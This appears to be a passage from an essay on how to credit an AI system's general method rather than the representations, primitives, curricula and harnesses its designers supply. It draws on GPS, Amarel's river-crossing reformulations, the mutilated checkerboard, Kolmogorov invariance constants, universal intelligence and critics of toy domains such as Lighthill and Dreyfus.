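# Telling General Problem-Solving Ability Apart from Hand-Chosen Representations

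## What makes a problem solver general, and where can its designers put knowledge?

In artificial intelligence, a general problem solver is a program that attacks many kinds of problem with one method, rather than doing a single job such as playing chess. Researchers have announced such programs since the 1950s, but their claims are hard to judge because someone always has to prepare a problem before a program can start on it. That person chooses a notation, supplies some basic operations, and perhaps picks practice examples. Good preparation can make a hard problem easy. When the program succeeds, part of the credit may therefore belong to its method and part to the people who prepared the problem, and the score alone is not enough to tell how much belongs to each.

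The difficulty dates back to the General Problem Solver (GPS). Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) presented it to an international computing congress in *Report on a general problem-solving program*, two years after they began work on it. GPS grew out of their Logic Theory Machine, which proved theorems in the logic of Whitehead and Russell, and they wanted to free the problem-solving method from that one subject. Norvig (1992), in *Paradigms of Artificial Intelligence Programming*, sums up the ambition as one program that could solve any problem, "given a suitable description of the problem", and most of what follows concerns that condition.

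### Means-ends analysis on one small problem

GPS uses means-ends analysis. It compares the current state with the goal, finds a difference, picks an operation that tends to remove that kind of difference, applies it, and compares again. If the operation cannot be applied yet, GPS sets up a smaller problem of the same sort, which is to make the operation applicable. Repeating this builds a tree of goals and subgoals.

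Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, uses a problem from symbolic logic to introduce the program: turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The letters stand for any statements at all, and GPS may change the starting expression only by applying rules from a fixed list. One rule swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". Another rewrites "A implies B" as "not-A or B". To choose among the rules GPS consults a table of connections, a chart that gives, for each kind of difference, the operators likely to reduce it. A solution then runs like this:

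| Current expression | Difference from the target | Rule the table points to |
|---|---|---|
| R and (not-P implies Q) | the two halves stand in the wrong order | swap the sides of an "and" |
| (not-P implies Q) and R | "implies" where the target has "or" | rewrite "A implies B" as "not-A or B" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q stand in the wrong order | swap the sides of an "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | none | |

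In each row, GPS works through three types of goal. For a "transform" goal, it compares the current expression with the target, part by part. If they differ, GPS sets a "reduce" goal and looks in the table for a rule. It then sets an "apply" goal for that rule, and the result goes into a new "transform" goal. GPS itself handles the loop, the tree of goals, the record of what it has tried and the choice of where to go next, and none of this is specific to logic.

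Somebody had to write the rest, including the format of the expressions, the list of rules, the routines that detect a difference between two expressions, and the table that links differences to rules. Somebody also had to rank the differences, so that GPS could drop a subgoal that looked harder than the goal it served. Even the unstated step between the second and third rows, where "not-not-P" turns into "P", belongs to the logic package, because Newell handles multiple negation signs there and not in the general program.

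That border is unusually clear because the designers built it into the code. The "GPS-Core" refers only to objects, operators and differences in the abstract. Everything particular to a subject sits in a separate part called a task environment. Newell gives rough sizes in words of computer memory: 4,700 for the core, 2,100 for logic, and 900 for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which three of each must cross a river in a two-person boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. So the logic part made up nearly a third of the code GPS used on a logic problem, and the puzzle part about a sixth of the code it used on the puzzle. These proportions are a poor measure of how much each part contributes to a solution, though, because a table of connections takes up very little memory but steers the whole search.

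These were also the only two task environments finished in that version. The puzzle needed its own routine for boat trips, because the rule format used for logic did not suit them, and its own test for whether a position was allowed. To add a third subject, a programmer had to work through some twenty headings in the guide, from the ordering of differences to the routine for comparing two objects. The University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a set of teaching notes, describes the program as an attempt at a mechanism that could solve problems in a new area once it had knowledge specific to that area.

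### What happened when GPS took on more tasks

Two subjects are thin evidence for a program with "general" in its name. George Ernst, working with Newell at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, set out to widen the range, and treated the quality of the problem solving on any one task as secondary. Their book, *GPS* (1969), a revision of a 1966 thesis, covers eleven tasks:

- missionaries and cannibals
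- a second river crossing, with a father and two sons
- the Tower of Hanoi
- a monkey that must reach some bananas
- a puzzle with three coins
- measuring out water with two jugs
- the bridges of Königsberg, a walk that Euler had proved impossible
- symbolic integration
- theorem proving in the predicate calculus
- parsing sentences
- completing a series of letters

*Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) treats the internal representation, the data structures into which a person had to translate each task, as the central obstacle, rather than the goal tree or the means-ends loop. The format has to be loose enough to express new kinds of problems but rigid enough for GPS's general routines, which can match, find differences and apply operators only if things are in predictable places in the data.

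A format built around particular targets, like the single expression in the logic problem above, cannot represent the target in integration, which is any expression without an integral sign. Addition and multiplication are also difficult, because a routine that compares two expressions position by position treats them as different when only the order of their terms differs. Ernst and Newell had to extend the format before GPS could handle such things. Some problems remain awkward even with the extension. In finding the cheapest route, for example, there is no end state to match against, because nothing in a route itself shows that it is the cheapest.

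The eleven tasks show that the core of GPS was not limited to logic and that one loop can drive a search through very different material. They give much less evidence about how GPS would handle a twelfth task, because a person wrote the objects, operators and differences for every task, and people, not GPS, enlarged the format where the old one fell short.

Newell drew a similar conclusion about the whole field in his essay "On the Representations of Problems", in Carnegie Institute of Technology's *Computer Science 1966 Research Review*. He describes problem solving as search in a "problem space", which consists of possible states of knowledge and operators that lead from one state to another. He writes that all the successes so far had come from an investigator who chose a task, found a suitable problem space for it, and then programmed a computer to search that space. This was true of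 chess, checkers, theorem proving and puzzles. He even doubted how far Arthur Samuel's checkers program could go by learning, since it learned only within the framework Samuel had given it.

In one case from Newell's essay, we can almost separate the program's contribution from its designer's. A line of identical soldiers must all fire at the same instant after the one at the end gives an order, but each soldier can signal only to his immediate neighbours. The problem is to find one set of instructions, with a fixed number of internal states, that every soldier can follow in a line of any length. With eight states, a soldier can be in up to 512 situations and react to each in eight ways, which gives about 10^462 candidate designs. Robert Balzer, at Carnegie, found an eight-state solution by hand that fires in the shortest possible time. He also wrote programs to search for designs, which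 showed that no four-state design works and found several variants of his eight-state one. But the essay reports that for the eight-state search, Balzer had to give the program much of what he had learned from his own solution.

The programs seem to deserve most of the credit for the four-state result, and Balzer most of the credit for the eight-state variants. Balzer also thought in different terms from his programs. He pictured signals that travel down the line, reflect off the end and cross each other, while the programs worked only with states and transitions. A reader who knew only that a computer had produced new eight-state solutions would badly overrate the search.

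### A definition of generality

Here, generality means success on problems that the designers did not prepare for. It comes in degrees and is relative to a range of problems. Whoever wrote the logic package prepared GPS for logic as a whole, so proving a new formula shows generality within logic. To show generality across subjects, GPS would have had to handle a new subject for which nobody had written a package.

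Competence on a single task does not make a program general. *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1983) describes a period, roughly 1965 to 1975, when researchers set "power" against "generality". Most early programs had shown that a machine could do one difficult, well-defined task, and critics replied that the same programs could not do the trivial things people do by common sense. Power often comes from preparing a program for its particular task. Hao Wang's theorem prover did much better than the Logic Theory Machine, and Wang argued that programmers should use the relevant results of mathematical logic. Doing so makes a better theorem prover, but it gives no evidence of how the program would do in other subjects.

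Some systems are universal only in principle. A program that tries every possible computer program in order of length will eventually find a solution to any problem that has a checkable one, but the search would take impractically long. A proof of universality shows that a system can express a solution, but not that it will find one with a realistic amount of time and computing power, so it is weak support for a claim that the system is general in practice.

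The definition allows a solver to start with knowledge, as every solver does, including people. Without any, a system would get nowhere. Newell argues that an intelligent system needs to search both through possible solutions and through its own memory for knowledge to guide that first search, so having knowledge is part of being intelligent. I think most evaluators would agree. Supplied knowledge becomes a problem only when someone credits the method with results that came from the knowledge. Expert systems, the programs of the 1970s that relied on large stores of specialist rules, illustrate this. Newell remarks that where such a program got by without search, the problems it solved were extremely easy relative to the knowledge in it. That relation is harder to quantify, though researchers have proposed several formal measures of generality that try to do so.

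### Four places where knowledge gets in

A designer can put knowledge into a system at four places.

Designers can put knowledge into the problem representation, meaning the states, objects, operators and notation in which the solver receives a problem. A person who describes the missionaries and cannibals puzzle by the number of missionaries on the left bank, the number of cannibals there, and the position of the boat has already worked out that individuals within each group are interchangeable. This reduces the number of conceivable positions from 128 to 32.

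Designers can also put knowledge in the primitives, the basic operations that the solver may combine into solutions. If a system is supposed to discover how to sort a list, and one of its primitives inserts an item at the right place in a sorted list, the system has little left to discover.

Systems that learn also have a curriculum, which is the choice and order of the tasks they train on. To teach a system to multiply, a trainer can train it first on addition and then on repeated addition, so that the solution to each task is part of the solution to the next.

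The newest of the four is the harness, the software around a language model that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. If a harness redraws a map of the visited squares after every move in a maze game, the model doesn't have to keep track of them itself.

GPS's designers supplied nearly all of its knowledge through the representation and the primitives. The surrounding software, a 1,100-word program called the Experimenter, handled input, output and set-up and, by Newell's account, had no part in the problem solving. The software around a present-day language model often does take part in it.

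Two research fields are especially useful for studying this because designers in both write down much of the knowledge they supply as an explicit list. One is program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from examples or a specification. A user might give the pair "Ada Lovelace" and "A. Lovelace", and the system looks for a program that turns the first into the second and does the same for other names. Often it searches only programs in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose primitives somebody chose for one kind of problem, such as editing text.

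Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns logical rules from examples and background knowledge, which is the facts and relations the learner has before it sees any examples. Given a list of who is whose parent and a few examples of grandparents, an ILP system can learn that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. The user normally also sets a language bias, which restricts the form of the rules the learner may consider.

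An evaluator can remove an item from such a list, or replace it with a less convenient one, and run the system again. This experiment can assign credit by measuring how much of the success remains when the designers' contribution changes and the method stays the same.

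## How much does the representation matter, and is any representation neutral?

Saul Amarel's 1968 paper *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* is the classic study of how much a problem's description can matter. It reformulates the missionaries and cannibals puzzle five times without changing the river, the boat or the rule that cannibals must not outnumber missionaries.

### Six descriptions of one river crossing

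Amarel began with the puzzle in English. His first formal description named every missionary and cannibal and recorded who stood on each bank and who sat in the boat, so a program had to consider people boarding one at a time. He then proved that if both banks are safe before and after a crossing, the boat is safe too, which made the separate rule about the boat redundant. A program can therefore treat a whole crossing as one step and ignore half-loaded boats.

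Even so, naming each person makes the puzzle larger than it needs to be. Amarel's next description records only the number of missionaries on one bank, the number of cannibals there, and the side the boat is on. This cuts the 2^7 = 128 positions to 4 × 4 × 2 = 32. John McCarthy compares the two totals in *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978) and remarks that with 32 positions even the simplest search program finds the answer quickly.

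Half of the 32 positions never come up. In twelve of these, the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on one bank. In two more, the boat is across the river from all six people. The last two have the missionaries and the boat on one bank and the cannibals on the other, and no safe crossing leads into or out of them. That leaves 16 legal, reachable positions, compared with 64 in the version with names. There are also only three safe opening crossings to consider, instead of 15.

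A fourfold difference in the number of positions matters little to a computer, but the ratio grows quickly with the size of the puzzle. With N people in each group, there are 2^(2N+1) positions if the representation names each person, and 2(N+1)^2 if it only counts how many of each group are on each bank. For ten missionaries and ten cannibals, that is 2,097,152 positions against 242.

The fourth description recast the search as the proof of a theorem, which made the logic clearer but left the amount of search unchanged. The fifth used a symmetry. A legal solution run backwards is also a legal solution if the two banks are swapped, so a program that explores forward from the start doesn't need a separate search backward from the goal. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings, but the program needs to explore only the first five, because the sixth joins the explored half to its mirror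 image.

For the last description, Amarel plotted the positions on a square grid, with missionaries along one axis and cannibals along the other. The safe positions form a letter Z. Moving along any of its three strokes is routine, and only the jumps between strokes are hard. Amarel combined the routine stretches into six large moves. With these, a program needs at most three leaps and, in his words, "practically no search", whatever the number of people or the boat's capacity. The grid also makes it easy to see why five missionaries and five cannibals cannot cross in a two-seat boat, because the boat is too small for the jumps.

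Amarel did all of this reformulating himself. He thought programs of the time could manage some of it, such as dropping the redundant rule and counting people instead of naming them, but he left open whether a program could come up with anything like the grid. He also held that finding a good representation is part of a problem solver's job. In his notes, McCarthy goes further, writing that an honest program should contain no more information than a person would have, and that even translating the puzzle from English into logic can add a hidden idea of how to solve it. He wanted a program that would read the English text and arrive at the counting description by itself. By that standard, a program that starts from the 32 positions begins with part of the problem already solved.

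### The mutilated checkerboard

McCarthy (1964) had already found a more extreme case in *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a checkerboard, dominoes cannot cover the rest. Every domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. McCarthy conjectured that programs for finding proofs would have great difficulty with this problem, because the counting argument does not translate easily into the logic they used.

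The proof depends entirely on the colours, which are not part of the question. *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, by Heule, Kiesl and Biere, describes how the problem is given to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false can satisfy a logical formula. The formula has one variable for each place where a domino could lie, and its clauses require exactly one domino on every square. A 20 × 20 board needs 760 variables, none of which represents colour. Most SAT solvers rely on an inference rule called resolution, and any resolution proof for this family of formulas grows exponentially with the size of the board. At the 2018 SAT Competition, no solver solved the two largest boards, 19 × 19 and 20 × 20, within 5,000 seconds.

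Better solvers have not removed the difficulty. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026), in *Apply All, Prove Once*, ran the solver Kissat on the 20 × 20 board, which produced a proof of more than 65 million clauses. They then wrote a proof generator that uses the colouring. It gives each horizontal domino a weight of 1 or 2, depending on the colour of its left-hand square, and adds the weights column by column, keeping only the remainder after division by 3. The total at the left edge of the board contradicts the total at the right edge. These proofs stay under a million clauses for boards up to about 140 × 140, and up to 384 × 384 when the generator can reuse lemmas.

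The colouring also has to suit the method. A formula can encode the colours without adding anything, by requiring at least one domino on each square of the more common colour and at most one on each square of the rarer colour. Heule and colleagues point out that formulas of this type are still hard for resolution but become easy for a solver that reasons with linear inequalities. The same knowledge can therefore help one method greatly and another hardly at all, so an evaluator cannot judge how much a representation helps without specifying which solver will use it.

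Their paper also contains a short proof that doesn't use colours. Two horizontal dominoes, one directly above the other, cover the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side. A solver can therefore rule out the first arrangement, because if the board can be covered at all, it can be covered without that arrangement. Ruling out this pattern and one other is enough to make a 50 × 50 board tractable. The researchers noticed the idea in proofs that a modified solver had generated, then wrote a separate tool to apply it to the whole board.

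At the far end are solvers built for a single family of problems, which *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) compares with a baseline. The baseline solved two of five test formulas from the chessboard family. A specialised solver whose proofs use linear inequalities solved all five, about 356,000 times as fast as the baseline, excluding the time for checking proofs. Two specialised solvers tied to other proof formats solved three and one. The solver that solved all five returns "unknown" on any input that does not fit its assumptions, so its score is evidence only about chessboard problems.

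### What one extra primitive is worth

The designer's influence in program synthesis is easiest to see with simple arithmetic. If a language has b primitives and a program is a sequence of d of them, there are about b^d candidate programs. With five primitives and a shortest solution of length eight, that is 5^8 = 390,625 candidates.

Now suppose the designer, who has looked at the task, adds a sixth primitive that combines most of the solution's steps, so that the shortest solution has length two. There are 6^2 = 36 candidates of that length, less than a ten-thousandth of the earlier number, though the search method has not changed. Amarel's large moves are primitives of this kind, since they reduce eleven crossings to at most three moves.

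Adding a primitive can also enlarge the search. If the sixth primitive is useless for the task, the program length stays at eight and the number of candidates rises to 6^8 = 1,679,616, more than four times the original number. If it shortens the program by even one step, the search is smaller than before, because 6^7 is only 279,936. A designer who cannot tell which primitive will help might include a hundred, which gives 10,000 programs of length two and 100 million of length four. A small language with exactly the right primitives is therefore a sign that whoever chose them knew the tasks.

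The formula is only a rough guide, because real languages rule out combinations that make no sense and a good search method tries promising candidates first. But the length of the solution is still in the exponent, and the designer can shorten it. Evaluators can express the resulting reduction in search in bits to compare it across systems.

### Why no method wins on every problem

The first obstacle to finding a neutral description in theory is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search and optimisation in 1997. In the theorem, a problem is any table that gives a score to each candidate in a finite list. A search method can learn a candidate's score only by testing it. Any two methods that never repeat a test perform equally well when averaged over all possible tables, with equal weight on each.

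For example, if three candidates can each pass or fail, there are eight possible tables of results. Whatever order a method tests them in, even if it adjusts the order as results come in, it finds a passing candidate on the first test in four tables, on the second in two, on the third in one, and never in the remaining one. When all eight tables have equal weight, earlier results carry no information about the untested candidates, so no method can use them to choose a better next test.

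The whole argument depends on the equal weighting. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley sharpened the theorem by showing that the methods tie exactly when every shuffling of the candidates' labels turns each table in the collection into another table in the collection. Ordinary collections of problems don't meet this condition. A program that sorts one list of numbers well usually sorts similar lists well, and shuffling the labels would destroy the similarity.

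Most tables also have no pattern. With 1,000 candidates there are 2^1000 pass-or-fail tables, and fewer than one in 2^100 of them has a description shorter than 900 bits. Anyone who sets a task in a few sentences is choosing one of these rare tables. So the usual reply to the theorem, that real problems have structure, is correct, and the theorem gives no reason to think a general problem solver is impossible.

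The reply leaves open which kind of structure is meant. "Structured" covers many kinds of regularity, and a method that exploits one kind may do badly on another. Equal weights amount to an assumption that experience never helps, so they aren't neutral. Dropping that assumption means making another one about which regularities count, and someone has to choose it.

### The constant in the invariance theorem

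A natural proposal is to favour simple problems and measure simplicity by program length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a universal machine U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. A universal machine can imitate any other machine when given a suitable prefix. This seems to remove the designer's influence, because the complexities of x on any two universal machines differ by at most a constant that depends on the machines but not on x.

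By the invariance theorem, the complexities K_U(x) and K_V(x) of a string x on any two universal machines U and V differ by at most a constant c that does not depend on x. The proof puts an interpreter for V, written for U, in front of any program for V, which gives a program that runs on U. The added length is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. *Law without law* (2017) gives the one-sided version for a closely related measure, in which complexity on a universal machine is at most complexity on any machine T plus a constant c_T.

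The theorem does not require that constant to be small. Suppose V is U with a built-in DSL for editing text, whose interpreter takes 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, to write on U. A solution that chains two of the DSL's six primitives then takes roughly five bits on V but could take up to 10,000 bits more on U. Both machines are universal, and the theorem holds for both because the constant covers the entire DSL. The constant could cover GPS's logic package in the same way.

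The 10,000 bits hardly matter for a gigabyte of data, which is why theorists can usually ignore them. But benchmark tasks are short, and their solutions often use only a few dozen primitives, so the constant can be far larger than the description length it is added to.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives an example showing that the choice of machine can change the length of a string's shortest program by any amount. If you toss a coin a million times and write down the results as a string, the shortest program for that string on an ordinary machine will almost certainly be about a million bits long. A second machine could print the string whenever its input is "0" and behave like the ordinary machine on whatever follows a "1". This machine is still universal, and on it the same string has a program one bit long.

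Most people would call the second machine rigged, and Müller tried to formalize that judgement. The rigged machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the rigged one. If unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, then a random walk that steps from each universal machine to the machines it imitates should spend most of its time at natural ones. The long-run share of time spent at each machine would then measure how natural it is.

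The walk never settles into a stable distribution. Müller constructed an endless chain of machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that rises towards 1, so a walk that enters the chain may never come back. The method works for some restricted sets of machines and removes part of the arbitrariness there, but someone has to choose the set. No set stands out, because relabeling all outputs with any reversible computable code, such as swapping every 0 with a 1, turns a set for which the method works into another for which it works equally well.

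Müller concludes that every attempt to get rid of the constants must fail. His theorems cover only his own construction, and the wider conclusion rests on an argument from symmetry. That argument is convincing against any criterion based only on which machine can imitate which. It does not rule out a choice on other grounds, such as an agreement among researchers to use one particular programming language, which would be a convention but could be a perfectly good one.

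### Universal intelligence and the choice of machine

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built on this foundation in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent takes actions, and an environment replies with observations and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, it does best by always guessing one, but if they are biased, it can earn more by noticing the bias.

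The formal measure adds up an agent's results over all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over environments ν, V is the agent's expected discounted reward in ν, and K(ν) is the complexity of ν. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply, and some agents score higher than others.

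*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but objects to the weights, because it does not accept the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, that motivates the formula. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure can be computed only in the limit, so turning it into a usable test is not straightforward. A test must generate the environments in a particular programming language, and the choice of language affects the scores.

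*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of machine can matter. It studies AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under weights like those in the formula. By construction, AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence, but only when measured on the machine that supplied its weights.

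Their main construction, the "dogmatic prior", begins with any computable policy, however silly. Half of the total weight goes to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The ordinary weights, scaled down, make up the rest. While AIXI follows the policy, its observations fit the punishing environment and the ordinary one equally well, so it never gathers evidence against the punishing one. If the scaling factor is 0.005, AIXI assigns the ordinary environment a probability of just under 1 percent. It therefore expects a reward of less than 0.01 from deviating, and will keep following the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even if another policy would earn 0.9.

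With a suitably different set of universal weights, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. A second construction scrambles the agent's first actions so that every policy is equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime. Leike and Hutter concede that the machine in the second construction is unnatural, since its shortest program must be longer than the agent's lifetime.

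A bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes for a system that predicts the next symbol of a computable sequence, because the system receives the right answer after every guess. An agent, however, learns only about the actions it takes, so a bad starting assumption can keep it from ever trying the action that would correct that assumption. Leike and Hutter mention that extra exploration alleviates the problem.

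Two machines can be close by the usual standard and still rank agents in opposite ways. In the dogmatic construction, every environment keeps at least 0.005 of its former weight. Losing one bit halves the weight, so no environment loses more than eight bits. If the policy is simple, the threatening environment also has a short program on the ordinary machine. One could reply that nobody would use a machine built this way, and that sensible machines differ by modest constants because an interpreter for one ordinary programming language written in another is not very long. This is a fair point about prediction and about long strings, but modest constants do not prevent the intelligence measure from depending heavily on the choice of machine.

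Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), discusses stricter rules, such as requiring an acceptable machine to have a short compiler on some reference machine, or the reverse. Someone still has to choose the reference machine under such rules.

### What follows for a finite benchmark

Any finite benchmark is trivial on some machine. For a benchmark of 400 tasks, a designer can build in the 400 solutions as primitives and name each one in about nine bits. The machine is still universal, and the theory allows it. Real DSLs fall somewhere between a machine with the solutions built in and a bare programming language, and we can't tell where from the score.

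A claim that a system solved a benchmark "from scratch" therefore needs a statement of what the system started with. No notation or starting language is neutral enough to make that statement unnecessary. Notations and languages can still differ in quality, and comparisons can still be useful. Two systems that start from the same description and the same primitives can be compared directly, although the result may favour whichever method suits that description, as the checkerboard formulas show.

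A designer can hide answers in the constant only for tasks they know about or can guess. So if the primitives are fixed before someone else chooses the tasks, the constant can still contain useful general knowledge but not a list of solutions.

The number of tasks also matters, because a designer supplies a DSL only once. A 10,000-bit DSL used for ten tasks averages 1,000 bits per task, which may well be more than each solution contains. If the same DSL is used for 10,000 tasks that nobody had prepared for, the average falls to one bit, and the DSL can no longer account for much of the success on any single task.

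## What did the critics of toy domains show?

A toy domain is a small artificial setting, such as a table with a few blocks on it, that researchers use in place of the real world. Critics have made two complaints about programs that work in such settings, often without separating them. One is that the domain is so small that success there gives little reason to expect success elsewhere. The other is that the designers had already solved much of the problem themselves when they described it to the program. A program may succeed in a tiny domain without such help, while a program for a large, practical domain may owe almost all its success to it.

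### SHRDLU and the blocks world

The best-known toy domain is that of SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1970. It converses in typed English about a simulated robot arm and a table that holds five blocks, three pyramids and a box. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a sample conversation of 44 exchanges. When the person asks for a big red block, SHRDLU first moves away the green block on top of it. It has no definition for the word "steeple", but after the person defines one as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, it can build one.

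SHRDLU relies heavily on its knowledge of the table to understand commands. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean to put the pyramid that is on the block into the box, or to put the pyramid on the block that is in the box. The program tries the first reading, searches its list of facts, finds no blue pyramid on a block, and switches to the second. This works because the list is complete, so if SHRDLU can't find an object in it, the object isn't there. A listener in ordinary conversation rarely has that guarantee.

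Winograd chose the small world deliberately. He thought that nobody could study language apart from other knowledge, and that nobody could give a program everything a person knows, so he gave SHRDLU deep knowledge of very little. He also described what it lacked. If a speaker asks for the tool box because they dropped a Coke bottle on a table "and it broke", "it" means the table, but if they ask for furniture polish, "it" means the bottle. Listeners work this out from what the speaker probably wants, and SHRDLU had only the most primitive means of doing so.

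The philosopher John Haugeland made the point in 1985 with an imaginary dialogue, which The Universe of Discourse's *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026) reproduces. Someone offers SHRDLU a squirt gun in trade for a big red block. The word "trade" isn't in SHRDLU's vocabulary, and each definition contains another word that isn't either. Haugeland concluded that a micro-world gets rid of the essential questions of AI instead of simplifying them, although he credited Winograd's group with the important discovery that the world does not divide into independent fragments.

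Haugeland invented the exchange, but it is a fair prediction of what SHRDLU would do and shows how narrow the program's range was. It does not show that anyone gave SHRDLU's method credit that belonged elsewhere. Winograd said he was studying how grammar, meaning and deduction interact, and within the blocks world they did interact as he described.

### Lighthill's charge and McCarthy's answer

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university research there, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view of AI. His survey appeared with replies in the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues. Lighthill concluded that programs for puzzles, games and block stacking were effective "when and only when" the programmers had put in a substantial amount of human knowledge about the particular problem. Without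 it, the programs ran into the combinatorial explosion, the very fast growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets bigger. He admired SHRDLU as a study of language but expected its methods to fail in any much wider domain, since a large computer had been only just enough for slow conversation about a table top. Because of the report, the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

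Lighthill's most specific example was chess. Programs of the time looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula that people had built from their own experience of the game. Lighthill argued that the skill was in the formula and that the computer supplied only speed and reliability.

John McCarthy replied to Lighthill in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* (1974) that experience with chess programs had shown otherwise. Programs usually made mistakes because they failed to examine the right line of play, and only rarely because they misjudged the final position. Newer programs often had simpler evaluation functions than older ones. This corrects Lighthill about the source of the programs' skill, but it does not fully answer him, because people also wrote the rules that selected which moves to examine. The chess programs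 of about 1975 are better evidence of the machine's contribution. Newell recounts that they examined a million positions per move in tournament play.

Lighthill and McCarthy also meant different things by "heuristic". Lighthill meant stored human experience with a type of problem, so by his definition any success of a heuristic program was a human success. McCarthy used the ordinary meaning, a device that reduces a search. In this sense, GPS's means-ends analysis is a heuristic, though it contains no knowledge of logic or river crossings. GPS's table of connections does contain such knowledge, so it is closer to Lighthill's meaning.

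McCarthy did not deny that people had to put in detailed knowledge by hand. He thought Lighthill had mistaken the central research problem, how to represent knowledge in a program, for a disappointment. He also criticized his own field, writing that every now and then someone announces a general scheme that can handle any problem if the machine is given the specific knowledge a human has about it. His examples were GPS and PLANNER, the language SHRDLU used for its deductions. He complained too of papers with "look ma, no hands" disease, which report that a computer did something new without explaining which mechanism made it possible.

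Lighthill doubted that a general-purpose program would appear in the twentieth century, and none did. His specific judgements were less accurate. He described handwriting recognition as completely out of reach, but by the 1990s machines were reading handwritten cheques and addresses. McCarthy lost a £250 bet on how far computer chess would get by 1978, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. McCarthy had expected master-level play to require recognising "chess ideas". Deep Blue instead relied on enormous search and an evaluation function that its designers had built with help from grandmasters, so both the search method and human knowledge deserve credit for the result.

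### Dreyfus and the everyday world

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT in the 1960s, and Stuart Dreyfus made a deeper objection in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). Researchers had hoped to make domains like the blocks world gradually more realistic and then combine them. The Dreyfuses argued that no number of such domains would add up to everyday life, because activities like business or theatre make sense only against a background of common human concerns, and a microworld contains no part of that background. They cited Winograd, who had "lost faith" in AI and was teaching the philosopher Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford.

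The critics also argued, following Wittgenstein, that anyone who divides a situation into facts and rules does so for some purpose, and that the choice of elements reflects that purpose. If this is right, no description of a problem is free of its author's goals. This gives an evaluator reason to suspect that a description contributed to a result, but because the argument applies to descriptions in general, it can't be used to measure how much a particular one contributed.

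AI researchers mostly did not answer it. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, a leader of AI research at MIT, had complained that people praised Dreyfus's earlier work because they liked its conclusions and did not care about the quality of its arguments. Newell later admitted that the field's replies had not engaged with the central objection.

The critics' diagnosis has held up better than their pessimism. Nobody reached common sense by joining microworlds together, but language models got much of the way there by learning from very large amounts of text. The Universe of Discourse describes a conversation from February 2026 in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, was asked to imagine a blocks world and then given Haugeland's offer. Claude replied that it had no way to receive a squirt gun, but offered to add a red block anyway. When the user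 proposed assigning ownership of both items instead, Claude accepted the deal. This was one informal conversation, but Claude handled the offer without anyone defining "trade" for it. The Dreyfuses had suggested that the everyday background might call for pattern recognition, which was the strength of the neural networks that most AI researchers had by then abandoned.

### Names that promise too much

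In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about the names they gave parts of their programs. A programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question, he argued, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a note on a later essay by Melanie Mitchell, quotes both the warning and the remedy.

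A person can tell SHRDLU that the blue pyramid is theirs, and the program can then answer questions about what they own. Replacing the word "own" with "G0034" makes it clear that the relation is a label the program attaches to objects and looks up later. Nothing in the program connects this label with buying or lending, and readers supply that connection from the English word.

Renaming doesn't change how such a program runs, so McDermott's test cannot show whether a result came from the representation or the method. It does correct the reader's estimate of what the program achieved. An evaluator needs that correction first, because if the program was only looking up labels, there is no understanding to credit to either the representation or the method.

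### AM and EURISKO

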